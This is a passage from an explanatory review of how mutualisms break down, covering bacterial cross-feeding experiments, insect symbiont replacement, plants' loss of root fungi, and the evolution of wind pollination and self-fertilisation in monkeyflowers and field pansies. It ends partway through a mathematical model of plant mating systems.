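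After one strain returned to autonomy, the team could no longer detect the other strain, which needed tryptophan, in the cultures of pairs that survived tetracycline. The newly independent bacteria had either outcompeted it or reduced it to numbers too small for the test to pick up.

Finding no tryptophan-producing colonies among the 540 tested does not prove that a return to autonomy was impossible. Even if the colonies had been independent samples, up to about 0.6% of the bacteria could still have been able to make tryptophan. They were not independent, since an average of nine came from each population. But a mutant that no longer needed a struggling partner would have had a considerable advantage and should have become common wherever it arose. Finding none in any of the populations sampled is therefore fairly strong evidence that such mutants were at least rare.

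The tryptophan strain could not make tryptophan, but it lived without its partner for as long as the researchers put tryptophan in the medium. By the definition used here, it was autonomous in those surroundings. It still needed tryptophan, but could get it from either another bacterium or the medium. Tyrosine in the medium probably also reduced the advantage of regaining the ability to make it, which would explain why the tyrosine strain regained that ability less often when it lived alone. A substitute from the surroundings can therefore free a species from its partner without restoring its ability to produce the service.

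Long association can also reduce an organism's ability to use a substitute. Pauli and colleagues later exposed the surviving strains to the same drugs again, with and without added amino acids. Strains that had evolved alone grew much better together when given the amino acids, but pairs that had evolved together gained no significant benefit. The team suspects that these partners had come to rely on each other for more than the two amino acids, which would explain why supplying those alone did not help significantly.

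### Repairing one fault and rebuilding a pathway

The researchers had deleted one gene from each strain, so the difference between the tyrosine and tryptophan strains can't be explained by one having lost more genes than the other. Neither could recover its gene by reversing a mutation. Pauli and colleagues suggest that the tyrosine strain may have picked up the missing gene from its partner, or that another of its genes took over the job, but they did not establish which.

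*Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* gives a more complete answer for a different pair of strains. One lacked the gene ilvA and could not make the amino acid isoleucine, and the other lacked metA and could not make methionine. The researchers exposed 48 populations of the pair to 3% salt and another 48 to p-nitrophenol, a toxic pollutant, and followed them for about 80 generations. The populations shrank by orders of magnitude, but 37 recovered in the salt and 41 in the toxin. In every population that recovered, the strain that could not make methionine had died out, and the other strain was living without added isoleucine.

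The survivors still had no ilvA gene, but other enzymes had replaced its function. For example, the enzyme MetB normally helps to make methionine, but a side reaction can produce the same compound that the missing enzyme would have made. Of the 15 sequenced populations that had recovered from salt, 14 had a mutation in exactly one of three genes that affect this side reaction, metB and two others. In the toxin, 14 of 15 populations had mutations in leuA, a gene involved in making leucine. One small change in MetB restored growth almost to the level of bacteria that had never lost ilvA, while another change in the same enzyme helped much less.

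Autonomy was enough to save these bacteria, since others of the same stock that had never depended on a partner did not decline towards extinction at the same doses of salt or toxin. The bacteria that had recovered from one stress also grew about as well under the other, which suggests that they recovered more by escaping a weak partnership than by adapting to a particular stress.

In the control cultures without salt or toxin, both strains were still present after 80 generations, even though the isoleucine strain was only one mutation away from independence. Ending a mutualism through such a mutation takes time, because the mutation has to arise and its carriers have to become common.

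Chance and population size also influenced which strain escaped dependence. The isoleucine strain outnumbered its partner by 2.5 to 1 in good conditions, so it had more cells in which a useful mutation could occur. It may also have had more ways around its missing gene. The researchers think that if both strains could easily have bypassed their losses, either or both might have survived.

These results weaken the idea that a missing gene means a permanently missing ability. They are less informative about very old partnerships, because the bacteria had each lost only one gene and kept the rest of the pathway. A single altered enzyme could therefore restore it. If an organism had lost ten consecutive enzymes, replacing one would bring no benefit, so selection would not preserve that first repair until the others appeared. Algae that need thiamine, another vitamin, often fall between these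 cases. They retain part of the pathway and can live on one of its intermediate compounds, according to Kazamia and colleagues. They cannot make thiamine from scratch, but they do not need to obtain the finished vitamin.

### Insects with inherited bacteria

Many insects carry bacteria that mothers pass to their offspring and that make nutrients missing from the insects' food. These partnerships are old, and the insects have no pathway to repair for making the essential amino acids, because animals cannot make them. If deep dependence prevented partnerships from ending, these would be among the least likely to end.

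Grain weevils partly end their partnership with bacteria in every generation. In *Insects recycle endosymbionts when the benefit is over*, a 2014 paper, Aurélien Vigneron and colleagues tracked the bacteria inside these beetles, which help supply the building blocks of the hard outer shell. The bacteria multiply in the young adult while the shell is forming, and the weevil's cells digest them once it is finished. Females keep some bacteria in their ovaries and pass them on to their eggs. An individual weevil therefore stops maintaining most of its bacteria as soon as it no longer needs them, much as market theory would predict, but the species remains in the partnership because the next generation will also need a shell.

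The weevils' bacteria are also fairly new. Within roughly the past 30,000 years, they seem to have replaced *Nardonella*, a bacterium that had lived in weevils for tens of millions of years. The weevils stopped depending on *Nardonella* but continued to depend on bacteria.

Aphids live on plant sap, which contains too few essential amino acids, and nearly all of them get the rest from a bacterium called *Buchnera*. The association is more than 100 million years old. But Rebecca Chong and Nancy Moran reported in *Evolutionary loss and replacement of Buchnera, the obligate endosymbiont of aphids* (2018) that one group of aphids had lost *Buchnera* and instead carried an unrelated bacterium that could make the missing amino acids. Another group has a yeast-like fungus instead of *Buchnera*.

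Cicadas have repeatedly replaced a partner. Most rely on two bacteria, *Sulcia* and *Hodgkinia*, which make different essential amino acids. Yu Matsuura and colleagues examined 24 Japanese species for *Recurrent symbiont recruitment from fungal parasites in cicadas*, also published in 2018. All 24 had *Sulcia*, but only nine still had *Hodgkinia*. The other 15 instead had yeast-like fungi, whose closest relatives are parasites that kill cicadas. The team sequenced the genome of one of these fungi and found that it could probably make almost all the amino acids and vitamins, more than enough to make up for the loss of *Hodgkinia*.

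Gene loss in the bacteria may help to explain these replacements. Bacteria confined to insects for millions of years also accumulate genetic damage, and the *Hodgkinia* that remained in the nine species had unstable genomes. The cicadas could not do without the service, but the bacteria were probably getting worse at providing it, while a newly arrived fungus still had nearly all its genes. It is unclear whether the bacteria failed before the fungi took over or were still adequate when the fungi made them redundant.

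Autonomy is rarer in these insects, but it does occur. Most leafhoppers drink sap and have bacteria that supply the nutrients it lacks. One large subfamily, the Typhlocybinae, feeds instead on the contents of leaf cells, which are more nutritious, and has lost these bacteria. These leafhoppers get essential amino acids from their food and have not regained the ability to make them.

Among sap-feeding insects with inherited bacteria, deep dependence seems to end in replacement more often than in autonomy, but nobody has counted both outcomes across a fair sample of insects. The *E. coli* experiments can't show which is more common, because the flasks contained only two strains. With no third microbe available to take over, every partnership that ended had to end in autonomy or extinction. In nature, a host that has lost a whole pathway may encounter many microbes that still have it, and taking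 one in can restore the pathway in a single step, when evolving it again might require dozens of mutations. Gene loss therefore makes a species much more dependent on a service than on the partner that currently provides it. It can also make a separation permanent, since plants that stop hosting root fungi tend to lose the genes they would need to host them again.

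## What plants had in place when they gave up root fungi

Plants that no longer host AM fungi provide the best test of whether a partnership can end permanently without a substitute. Most seed plants still host the fungi, but many lineages have lost them independently. If a substitute is necessary, lineages that lost the fungi without one should be rare or short-lived.

Fossils record very few of these losses, so biologists infer them from living plants. They start with a family tree built from DNA, with branches measured in millions of years, and note which living species on it host the fungi. They assume that a lineage with the fungi has a certain chance of losing them in each million years, and that a lineage without them has a certain chance of regaining them. These chances are called transition rates. For any pair of rates, a computer can calculate the probability of the pattern seen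 in living species, counting every history that could have led to it. Biologists choose the rates that make this pattern most probable and use them to calculate how likely each ancestor is to have had the fungi.

For example, suppose that two sister species lack the fungi, but a more distant relative has them, and so did the ancestor of all three. Each branch has a 5% chance of losing the fungi, and no lineage regains them. The sisters' shared ancestor could have lost the fungi, which has a probability of 5%, or each sister could have lost them separately, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.24%. A single loss is therefore about 21 times as likely. But if a botanist wrongly recorded one sister as a host, the most likely history would be a loss in the other sister alone, which would make the loss look more recent than it probably was.

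### About 25 losses in 3,736 species

Werner and colleagues applied this method to 3,736 seed plant species from 230 families. Their model allowed lineages to fall into different classes, each with its own rates of losing and regaining the fungi. They compared versions with one to five classes using the AICc, a score that is lower when a model fits better and includes a penalty for complexity. The score was 3,231 with one class, 2,598 with two and 2,461 with three. Adding a fourth class raised it by only about two points, so the exact number of classes is less certain than the need for more than one.

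Evolution strongly favours having the fungi in the largest class, which has 2,616 species, and strongly favours not having them in the smallest, which has 291 species from only eight families. The remaining 829 species belong to a labile class, in which lineages lose and regain the partnership more easily.

The common ancestor of seed plants almost certainly had AM fungi (99.6% probability). The team repeated the analysis on 100 alternative family trees to check how much the count of losses depended on the tree used. The median was 25.4 losses, with a standard deviation of 7.7, so a true figure of 18 or 33 would not be surprising.

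### What replaced the fungi

The most common substitute was another root partner, which 820 of the species had. Ectomycorrhizal fungi wrap the root tips of pines, oaks and beeches in a sheath and grow between the outer root cells. Orchids and heathers have their own kinds of fungi, which form coils inside root cells. All of these fungi bring the plant nutrients from the soil. *Should I stay or should I go* (Correia 2018) puts the orchid type at about 9% of plant species, the ectomycorrhizal type at 2% and the heather type at 1%. About 8% of the species that botanists have studied form no such partnership.

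Werner and colleagues also counted nitrogen-fixing bacteria, which live in root swellings called nodules and turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. The bacteria are at best a partial substitute for the fungi because they do not supply phosphorus. The origin of nodules coincides with a loss of AM fungi in some relatives of oaks but not in legumes, many of which host both the bacteria and the fungi.

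Only 109 species had a way of getting nutrients that did not involve a partner. Cluster roots have a large surface and release acids that free phosphorus bound to soil particles. Carnivorous plants digest insects, mostly in traps formed from their leaves. Parasitic plants take what they need from the roots or stems of other plants, or from fungi. In *Plant relationships breakdown when they meet new 'fungi'*, a short account of the research for general readers, Werner and West write that another partner had replaced the AM fungi in most cases. Partner switching thus seems more common than abandonment in plants, as it is in sap-feeding insects.

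Several of these substitutes occur where AM fungi probably work badly. Carnivorous plants often grow in bogs with very few nutrients, cluster roots help in soils with so little phosphorus that even an efficient fungus can collect hardly any, and ectomycorrhizal fungi cope better with cold. Werner and colleagues suggest that the substitutes allowed plants to compete in such habitats. If so, some of the 25 losses involved both a new source of nutrients and AM fungi that were supplying little.

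### Four combinations of fungus and substitute

A plant can have the fungi, a substitute, both or neither. Werner and colleagues compared two models of how lineages move between these four states. In the first, a lineage's chance of losing the fungi is the same whether or not it has a substitute. In the second, having either one can affect the chance of gaining or losing the other. The second model's AICc score was 429 points better, and a difference of 10 is usually considered strong evidence.

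| State | Result in the reconstruction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AM fungi, no substitute | Stable; the original state | Most seed plants |
| AM fungi and a substitute | Less stable; can lead to a full switch | 131 species that also host ectomycorrhizal fungi |
| Substitute, no AM fungi | Stable | Pines |
| Neither | Unstable; all cases arose within the past 30 million years | Plants in the cabbage order |

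Lineages seldom leave a stable state. But plants with neither the fungi nor a substitute regained the fungi at about ten times the rate at which plants with only the fungi lost them. If lineages could move only between these two states, about 91% would have the fungi in the long run.

Plants also rarely have both partners, perhaps because they gain little from two that each take carbon and supply much the same nutrients. Insects more often keep an old partner alongside a new one, and their two microbes can specialise in different tasks.

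Plants can lose the fungi before or after they gain a substitute, but losing the fungi first may not be safe. If 100 lineages lost the fungi with nothing to replace them, ten might soon evolve cluster roots, 30 regain the fungi and 60 die out. Every surviving lineage without the fungi would then have a substitute, although none had one when it lost them. Survivors are not a random sample of the lineages that lost the fungi, so a substitute may be necessary for a loss to last even if the loss can happen without one.

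The link between losses and substitutes held in all 100 alternative trees. It also held when the team simulated errors in a quarter of the reports that AM fungi were present and a quarter of the reports that they were absent. Such errors are a real risk because other fungi can look like AM fungi under a microscope and sparse AM fungi are easy to miss.

Neither test shows that the substitutes caused the losses. A move to a bog, for instance, could have made the fungi less useful and carnivory more useful at the same time. The evidence is also limited because the 3,736 species represent only about 25 separate events. Orchids probably inherited their fungi from a single ancestor that switched, so they are closer to one observation than to hundreds. The method allows for shared ancestry, but a few ancient switches with many descendants can still make the statistical support look stronger than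 it is.

### Plants that use the fungi only sometimes

Maherali, Oberle and colleagues (2016), in *Mutualism persistence and abandonment during the evolution of the mycorrhizal symbiosis*, reconstructed the same history with about 3,000 species. They put plants with a weak partnership, those commonly found either with or without AM fungi, in a separate category. Lineages seldom went directly from a full partnership to none, or to ectomycorrhizal fungi, and those that did generally did not return. Lineages more often passed through a weak partnership before losing the fungi.

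Lineages in that intermediate category, however, were about ten times as likely to return to a full partnership as to lose the fungi. A weakened partnership still seems to be the usual route to abandonment. Maherali and colleagues infer that it is a necessary step, but that is a little too strong, since their reconstruction includes some direct losses.

Werner and colleagues found the same route without defining an intermediate category in advance. The median species in their labile class had AM fungi in 17% of its observations, compared with 100% and 0% in the two stable classes. Levin and Loch-Temzelides designed their coordination game to explain this pattern.

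The route makes sense if less dependent partners leave more often. A plant that grows without the fungi in some places already has roots that can meet its needs there, so better roots or a move to different soil could be enough to end the partnership. An obligate plant would have to replace everything the fungi provided all at once.

### What the genes of carnivorous plants show about the order

A plant needs a set of genes to let AM fungi into its roots and exchange nutrients with them. In *Comparative Phylogenomics Uncovers the Impact of Symbiotic Associations on Host Genome Evolution*, Delaux, Varala and colleagues (2014) found that the lineage of thale cress, a relative of cabbage, had lost many of these genes along with the fungi. Botanists can use the genes to check what they see in root samples under the microscope, since a plant that lacks most of them is unlikely to be a host. The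 genes can also help show whether a lineage gained a substitute for the fungi before or after losing them.

Montero, Freund and Fukushima (2025), in *Convergent losses of arbuscular mycorrhizal symbiosis in carnivorous plants*, searched for 75 symbiosis genes in 16 genera of carnivorous plants and found that 14 genera lacked most of them. Carnivory evolved several times, and the order in which plants became carnivorous and lost the symbiosis varied.

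In *Brocchinia reducta*, a South American relative of the pineapple, carnivory seems to have come before the loss of root fungi. Montero and colleagues found 50 of the 75 genes in this plant. When they grew it with AM fungi, they saw only about a dozen arbuscules, the branched structures inside root cells where plant and fungus exchange nutrients, in the roots of three plants, and all of the arbuscules were small and stunted. A close relative that does not eat insects formed normal ones, but they tested only one plant of that species, so the comparison needs repeating. They think *B. reducta* is in the early stages of losing the partnership, which would make it a rare living example of a plant that has a working substitute and is losing its ability to host its old partner.

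The order was reversed in the Caryophyllales, a large group that includes sundews and the Venus flytrap as well as cacti, beets and carnations. Both the carnivorous species and the rest of the group, across 23 families, lacked the symbiosis genes. An early ancestor must have lost the fungi, and carnivory evolved later in some of its descendants. The order is unknown in the Australian pitcher plant *Cephalotus*, which lacks 60 of the 75 genes. Its closest relative with a sequenced genome, the starfruit, has nearly all of them, but the two lineages separated about 66 million years ago, which leaves time for either change to have come first.

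*Roridula gorgonias*, a South African plant covered in sticky hairs, catches insects and still has a working partnership with AM fungi. It has 67 of the genes and formed normal arbuscules within six weeks. It has no digestive enzymes. A bug that lives on the plant eats the trapped insects, and the plant absorbs nutrients from the bug's droppings. Montero and colleagues suggest that the plant may still need the fungi because it shares its prey. If they are right, a substitute that supplies only part of what a plant needs may not end the partnership.

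Plants that switch partners seem to keep more of the old symbiosis genes than plants that abandon the partnership. Three species in the heather family, which host a different kind of fungus, still had 42–53% of these genes, probably because they use some of them with their new partner. Two relatives that live as parasites on fungi had only about 20%. A plant that has switched may therefore regain its old partner more easily than one that has abandoned it, although nobody has shown that half of the genes would be enough.

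Plants have repeatedly lost nitrogen-fixing nodules as well. Genome comparisons published in 2018 showed that many relatives of nodule-forming plants had lost NIN, a gene that nodules require, or had only damaged copies. These plants could still get nitrogen from the soil, with or without AM fungi, so they had a partial substitute for nodules from the start.

### Old lineages with no known substitute

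The cabbage, carnation and sedge families are the main difficulty for the view that a loss lasts only if the plant has a substitute. Bruyant, Gillespie and colleagues (2026), in *Helotiales fungi as potential nutritional partners for non-mycorrhizal plants*, searched 67 plant genomes for five essential symbiosis genes. Three help the plant establish the partnership, and two help it pass fats to the fungus. The team found versions of these genes in all 11 host families they examined but in none of the three non-host families. Close relatives of the non-hosts, such as cacti and rushes, also lacked them.

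This pattern suggests three ancient losses. Bruyant and colleagues date them to 88–97 million years ago in the cabbage family, 111–122 million in the Caryophyllales and about 90 million in the ancestor of sedges and rushes. According to Werner and colleagues, all plants with neither the fungi nor a substitute reached that state within the past 30 million years. If the gene evidence is right, some lineages have lasted three or four times as long in that state.

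Mistaken reports may account for much of the difference. Werner and colleagues counted a species as a host if even one report recorded AM fungi in its roots. Montero and colleagues found no convincing evidence of arbuscules in the Caryophyllales, although widely used lists include some of these plants as hosts. A few species wrongly listed as hosts across the group would make one old loss look like several recent ones, as in the example with the two sister species. They could also make it look as if plants had regained the fungi, which is implausible for plants that lack most of the genes.

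In *Evolutionary history of mycorrhizal symbioses and global host plant diversity*, Brundrett and Tedersoo (2018) note that most plants belong to genera, families or orders whose members all have the same kind of partnership or none. A report of a single host in a family of non-hosts is therefore doubtful. Werner and colleagues knew that some reports from the cabbage order were probably wrong, but they kept them because removing reports that didn't fit their family's pattern would have built the expected result into the data. They simulated mistakes as equally likely in every family, but the real ones may be concentrated in a few. The simulations are good evidence that losses and substitutes are linked, but weaker evidence for the 30-million-year limit.

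Other dates in this history are uncertain too. Werner and colleagues date the pines' switch to ectomycorrhizal fungi to more than 200 million years ago. Brundrett and Tedersoo place the origin of those fungi about 145 million years ago, and the oldest fossils of the partnership are only about 52 million years old, according to the Global Soil Biodiversity Initiative's *Understanding the evolution of the mycorrhizal symbioses*.

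Some of these old non-hosts may have substitutes that botanists have missed. Many sedges grow dense, brush-like roots that work much like cluster roots. Werner and colleagues counted these roots only where they had a positive report for the species or a close relative, so they probably classed some sedges that have a substitute as having none. They also suggested that some non-hosts might have unknown fungal partners, because researchers had found that a Helotiales fungus supplied phosphorus to a plant in the cabbage family.

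Bruyant and colleagues followed up this idea in 252 wild plants from seven French grasslands. The non-hosts generally had about as much phosphorus in their shoots as neighbouring plants with AM fungi. They had less at the two sites with the poorest soil, but the difference was not significant once the team allowed for how closely the plants were related. The mix of fungi in the roots predicted how much phosphorus the non-hosts accumulated. Of the 85 types of fungi that best predicted it, 24 belonged to the Helotiales.

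The team then grew non-hosts in low-phosphorus soil, with or without one of two Helotiales fungi from alpine roots. Both fungi more than doubled the total phosphorus in the shoots of a cabbage-family plant and a carnation-family plant. In a sedge, one fungus raised the phosphorus concentration by 30% and the other had no significant effect. To test whether the fungi delivered the phosphorus themselves, the team put radioactive phosphorus behind a mesh that fungal threads could cross but roots could not. The radioactive phosphorus reached the shoots of the cabbage-family and carnation-family plants. An AM fungus delivered far less to the same plants, and either had no effect on their growth or reduced it.

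These experiments show that Helotiales can feed non-hosts, but not that they replaced the AM fungi. The same types of Helotiales also live in the roots of plants that still have AM fungi, and the fungal communities of hosts and non-hosts differed only slightly. Bruyant and colleagues conclude that their survey does not support a switch to new fungal partners. They have not yet measured how much phosphorus the Helotiales supply in the wild. If the amount is small, the cabbage and carnation families will be strong evidence that a plant can give up AM fungi for tens of millions of years with no special replacement, as long as its ordinary roots are good enough for where it grows.

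## How plants stopped needing pollinators

Most plants that gave up root fungi did so too long ago for anyone to check whether the fungi were still useful at the time. The loss of pollinators is easier to study because some plants are giving them up now, and biologists have made others do so in a greenhouse. About 90% of flowering plant species rely on animals to move their pollen, according to *New calculations indicate that 90% of flowering plant species are animal-pollinated*. The animals usually get nectar or some of the pollen in return.

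A flower's anthers produce pollen and its stigma receives pollen, which then fertilises the ovules. The fertilised ovules become seeds. A plant can do without animal pollinators if the wind carries its pollen to other plants, or if it fertilises its ovules with its own pollen, which is called selfing. Both methods count as abandonment because neither needs another species.

### Pollination by wind

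Wind-pollinated flowers are usually small and plain, with anthers and stigmas exposed to moving air. They produce large amounts of small, smooth, dry pollen that travels as single grains, whereas insects tend to deliver pollen in clumps. *A phylogenetic analysis of the evolution of wind pollination in the angiosperms* (Friedman and Barrett, 2008) compared 560 species on a family tree of flowering plants. Only 7 of the 68 wind-pollinated species had nectar, while 398 of the 492 animal-pollinated species did. Plants seem to have lost their nectar mostly after switching to wind pollination, when it no longer benefited them.

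Wind-pollinated plants thus put less into nectar, petals and scent, but they have to make a lot of pollen. *Understanding plant reproductive diversity* (Barrett 2010) reports that in 19 wind-pollinated herbs, an average of 0.32% of the pollen reached a stigma. The range was 0.01% to 1.19%, compared with 0.03% to 1.9% in animal-pollinated species. Both groups therefore lose at least 98% of their pollen, although biologists long thought that wind wasted far more than animals do. A shortage of pollen limited seed production in only one of ten wind-pollinated species tested, whereas such shortages are common in plants that depend on animals.

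Wind has other drawbacks. It works poorly among dense vegetation, and Friedman and Barrett found that lineages in closed habitats returned to animal pollination more often than those in the open. Wind also blows pollen between flowers on the same plant. Barrett and colleagues expected seven species of sedge to be mainly outcrossing, with most seeds having two different parents, but all seven were largely selfing.

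Wind pollination has evolved from animal pollination at least 65 times. This figure dates from 1998, but *Floral traits underlying mating system differentiation in the wind-pollinated sister species*, a recent paper on wild rice, still uses it. The true number is probably higher. Friedman and Barrett's evolutionary tree had only one species per genus and showed a single origin in the order that includes beeches and oaks. *Evolutionary Origin of Prolonged Delayed Fertilization in the Fagaceae*, a closer study of the beech and oak family, infers separate origins in beeches, in oaks and in one of their relatives.

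Returns to insect pollination are much rarer. *Transition from wind pollination to insect pollination in sedges* (2011) notes that biologists know of only a handful, and describes one in detail. When the researchers kept insects away from two sedges that appeared to have made this change, seed production fell by 56–89%, while wind-pollinated sedges growing among them were unaffected. The two species had white or yellow flower heads, a scent that attracted insects, and pollen that moved less readily in a wind tunnel. Returns may be rare because a lineage that has lost all these traits has a lot to regain.

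### What a plant gains and loses by selfing

Plants that mostly fertilize themselves tend to have small flowers with little nectar, little pollen, and anthers close to the stigma. Botanists call this set of traits the selfing syndrome. The plant saves resources and can set seed even if no insect arrives.

Selfing also has a genetic advantage that doesn't depend on a shortage of insects. Suppose that insects fertilise every ovule in a population. For each ovule it produces, an outcrossing plant passes on an average of two copies of a gene, one in its own seed and one through its pollen in another plant's seed. A mutant that selfs all its ovules passes on two copies in each of its own seeds, and a third in another plant's seed if it still exports as much pollen as the other plants.

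The main disadvantage is inbreeding depression, the poorer survival and reproduction of inbred offspring. If it reduces the value of a selfed seed by a fraction δ, and insects fertilise a fraction p of the ovules of outcrossing plants, the two types pass on

outcrossing: 2p  selfing: 2(1 − δ) + p.

Selfing spreads if inbreeding depression (δ) is less than 1 − p/2, where p is the fraction of ovules that insects fertilise. If insects fertilise every ovule, selfing spreads when inbreeding depression is below 50%. If they fertilise only 40% of ovules, it spreads when inbreeding depression is below 80%. A shortage of pollinators therefore makes selfing much more likely to evolve, but selfing can also evolve without one.

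Over longer periods, selfing lineages also lose genetic variety, which could make it harder for them to adapt. Barrett thinks selfing has probably evolved many hundreds of times, more often than any other change in how flowering plants reproduce. Nobody has an accurate count, partly because selfing lineages are often short-lived.

### Why some plants turned to wind and others to selfing

A lack of insects can favour either wind pollination or selfing, and Friedman and Barrett propose that which one evolves depends on the flowers a plant already has. Most flowers contain both anthers and a stigma, so a small change in their positions lets pollen reach the stigma unaided. This is impossible when each flower is only male or only female. On Friedman and Barrett's evolutionary tree, 50 of 68 wind-pollinated species had single-sex flowers, compared with 98 of 492 animal-pollinated species. Wind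 pollination also evolved more often in lineages that already had single-sex flowers.

Plants in the genus *Linanthus* have ordinary two-sex flowers and two kinds of backup for unreliable insects. Friedman and Barrett report that wind also pollinates one species that cannot fertilise itself. In other species, the barrier to self-fertilisation broke down, and selfing provides the backup.

This explanation assumes that pollinators were failing, and Barrett concedes that there is remarkably little concrete evidence of this for wind pollination. Alternatively, plants may have moved into open, windy places where wind worked better, in which case wind pollination should have evolved more often in open habitats. Friedman and Barrett found that habitat made no significant difference to how often it evolved, only to how often it was lost. Open habitats seem to help wind pollination persist, but there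 is no good evidence that they trigger it. However, the evolutionary tree included only 68 wind-pollinated species, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect.

### Monkeyflowers without bees

The yellow monkeyflower, *Mimulus guttatus*, is a North American wildflower that mostly outcrosses but can also self-fertilize. For *Rapid evolution caused by pollinator loss in Mimulus guttatus* (2011), Bodbyl Roels and Kelly kept some populations in a greenhouse with bumblebees and others with no pollinators. The experiment involved about 40,000 plants, according to the BEACON Center, an evolution research centre.

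After five generations, the plants without bees produced more seed on their own, and the gap between their anthers and stigmas had shrunk. The populations had also diverged in many other traits, but only some of these differences matched whether a population had bees. Bodbyl Roels and Kelly concluded that the selfing syndrome evolves in stages: the traits that make selfing work evolve first, and plants put fewer resources into the rest of the flower later.

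*Pollinator loss causes rapid adaptive evolution of selfing* describes the plants' genomes after another four generations of the experiment. By then, the selfing plants had lost 13–24% of their genetic variation compared with the bee-pollinated plants, according to Zaske (2022) in *Self-pollinating plant shows rapid loss of genetic variation*. *Experimental evolution suggests rapid assembly of the ‘selfing syndrome’ from standing variation* describes a later experiment that followed 20 monkeyflower populations for ten generations. In this one, the selfing plants also had smaller flowers, but that may not be an adaptation, since inbreeding alone makes monkeyflowers smaller.

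Removing every bee at once is harsher than most declines in the wild. *Pollen limitation and natural selection on floral characters in the yellow monkeyflower* (2008) found that the usual pollen shortage in a natural setting did not affect selection on the traits that attract insects or allow selfing. Selection differed only in plants with a severe shortage. Monkeyflowers might therefore change little early in a decline and then change quite quickly.

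In other plants, a worse pollinator can be enough to cause more self-fertilisation to evolve. In *Real-time divergent evolution in plants driven by pollinators*, field mustard evolved to self-fertilise more when hoverflies pollinated it than when bumblebees did. Its nectar and flower size did not change, probably because the hoverflies still favoured plants with nectar and large flowers.

### Field pansies from old and new seed

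In *Ongoing convergent evolution of a selfing syndrome threatens plant–pollinator interactions*, Acoca‐Pidolle, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) compared old and recent field pansies, *Viola arvensis*, from four farmland sites around Paris. They grew seeds collected between 1992 and 2001, which botanic conservatories had stored, alongside plants collected at the same sites in 2021. Plants from old seed may differ simply because the seed is old, so the team first raised a generation of both kinds in a shared garden, where bumblebees pollinated them in separate cages, and then compared their 792 offspring.

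In *Flowers are letting pollinating insects down*, Acoca-Pidolle explains that the recent flowers were 10% smaller, had 20% less nectar and received fewer visits from bumblebees. All four sites had changed in the same direction. Genetic markers showed that the average selfing rate, the proportion of seeds fertilized by the plant's own pollen, had risen from 54% to 82% in 20 to 30 years.

John Kelly, who had also worked on the monkeyflowers, reviewed the evidence in *Rapid adaptation of Viola arvensis to pollinator declines* (2024). Chance changes in small populations were an unlikely cause, because they would not have moved the same traits in the same direction at all four sites. Inbreeding can shrink flowers without adaptation, but the team estimated that this effect was much smaller than the differences it had measured. Kelly reasonably attributes the changes to natural selection.

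The earlier *Resurrection ecology in Viola arvensis* (Cheptou, Imbert and Thomann, 2022) had found a similar shift, from 68% selfing in 1991 to 86% in 2012. Such comparisons can exaggerate the shift if inbred seeds die sooner in storage, because the old seeds that still germinate make the ancestors look more outcrossing than they were. According to Botany One's *Pansies undergo high speed evolution when pollinators disappear*, Cheptou's team calculated that seed deaths could not explain the whole change.

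A 2025 follow-up by Acoca-Pidolle, Gauthier and Cheptou, *Changes in pollen production, pollen heteromorphism and ovule production with increased selfing*, counted the pollen grains and ovules in 50 pansies from each of the eight old and new populations. It found no overall change in either, although selfing plants can usually manage with less pollen. This fits the monkeyflower result that the syndrome develops in stages. Unlike the monkeyflowers, the pansies show no significant loss of genetic diversity, according to *Evolutionary Footprint*. They were already selfing more than half the time in the 1990s, so the change was less abrupt.

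Plants don't always evolve to need pollinators less. *Not just flowering time* compared old and recent morning glory seed and found that flowers in some populations had become larger and more rewarding to pollinators over nine years. When insects are scarce, a plant may do better by competing harder for those that remain, especially if it cannot pollinate itself without them.

### Did the pollinators fail first?

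The monkeyflowers clearly lost their pollinators before they evolved a replacement, because the experimenters took the bees away. For the pansies, that order is an inference. *Wildflowers increasingly doing without insect pollinators*, a statement from the French national research centre (CNRS), supports it by citing a German study in which the mass of flying insects in protected areas fell by more than 75% in thirty years. That makes a decline around Paris likely, but the study didn't count insect visits to these pansies.

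The pansies could also pollinate themselves from the start. Acoca-Pidolle, Gauthier and Cheptou report that fruits contained as many seeds when the flowers had to self as when insects could reach them, so the decline in pollinators probably did not leave the plants short of seed. More likely, large flowers and nectar were no longer worth the resources they used, because they attracted fewer visitors to carry pollen to and from other plants. In the 1990s the same populations could already set seed alone, yet nearly half their seeds still had two parents. The ability to self had evidently not been enough to end the partnership by then, although the plants may already have been moving towards selfing.

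Geography gives weaker support for the view that pollinators usually fail first. Selfing populations often live at the edge of a species' range, on islands, or in other places with few pollinators. Barrett's examples are *Turnera* and *Eichhornia*, two groups of bee-pollinated plants whose selfing forms have colonised Caribbean islands. But a single selfing plant can found a colony, which a single outcrossing plant usually can't do. Selfing plants would therefore be common on islands even if they had evolved on the mainland among plenty of bees. Barrett notes that surprisingly few field experiments have tested whether a lack of pollinators drives the change to selfing.

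Selfing that spreads through its genetic advantage alone is the best candidate for a plant leaving good pollinators for something better. In theory this can happen whenever inbreeding depression is below 50%, but biologists have tested it even less than the shortage explanation. The closest case in Barrett's review is *Eichhornia paniculata*, which grows in temporary ponds. Its populations normally contain three forms of flower, and bees carry pollen mainly from one form to another. When a small population loses a form by chance, selfing plants can spread, partly through the genetic advantage and partly because they are assured of seed. This is only a partial example because a shortage of suitable mates comes first. None of these cases clearly shows plants abandoning effective pollinators for a better alternative.

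### Less nectar, fewer insects

The loss of pollinators may reinforce itself, in what the CNRS describes as a vicious circle. As insects become scarcer, selection favours plants that self-fertilise and produce less nectar. Less nectar supports fewer insects, which strengthens selection for self-fertilisation.

There is good evidence for the first half, at least in monkeyflowers. For the second half, the pansy study shows that bumblebees visit the modern flowers less, but not that there are fewer bumblebees as a result. A change in one farmland weed might have little effect on insects that have other flowers to feed on. The effect would matter more if many plant species changed together.

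Self-fertilization can make plants less attractive to pollinators before any adaptation takes place. Carr, Roulston and Hart (2014), in *Inbreeding in Mimulus guttatus Reduces Visitation by Bumble Bee Pollinators*, gave bees a choice of monkeyflowers in a greenhouse. The bees were 31% more likely to visit outbred plants than plants from one generation of selfing, and 43% more likely than plants from two. A single season with few insects could therefore lead to more selfing and make the next generation less attractive to bees.

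Acoca-Pidolle, in *Irreversible evolution of plant mating system easily triggered by pollinator declines*, uses a mathematical model to ask whether plants would recover if the insects came back. Each plant has a trait x between 0, a tiny flower that selfs easily, and 1, a large flower with its anthers far from its stigma. The population average is X, and pollinator abundance p also runs from 0 to 1. Large flowers attract more visits but make selfing harder, by an amount c. If insects judge flowers by their absolute size, selection favours larger flowers only when

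p[2(1 − δ)cX² + δX] > (1 − δ)c.

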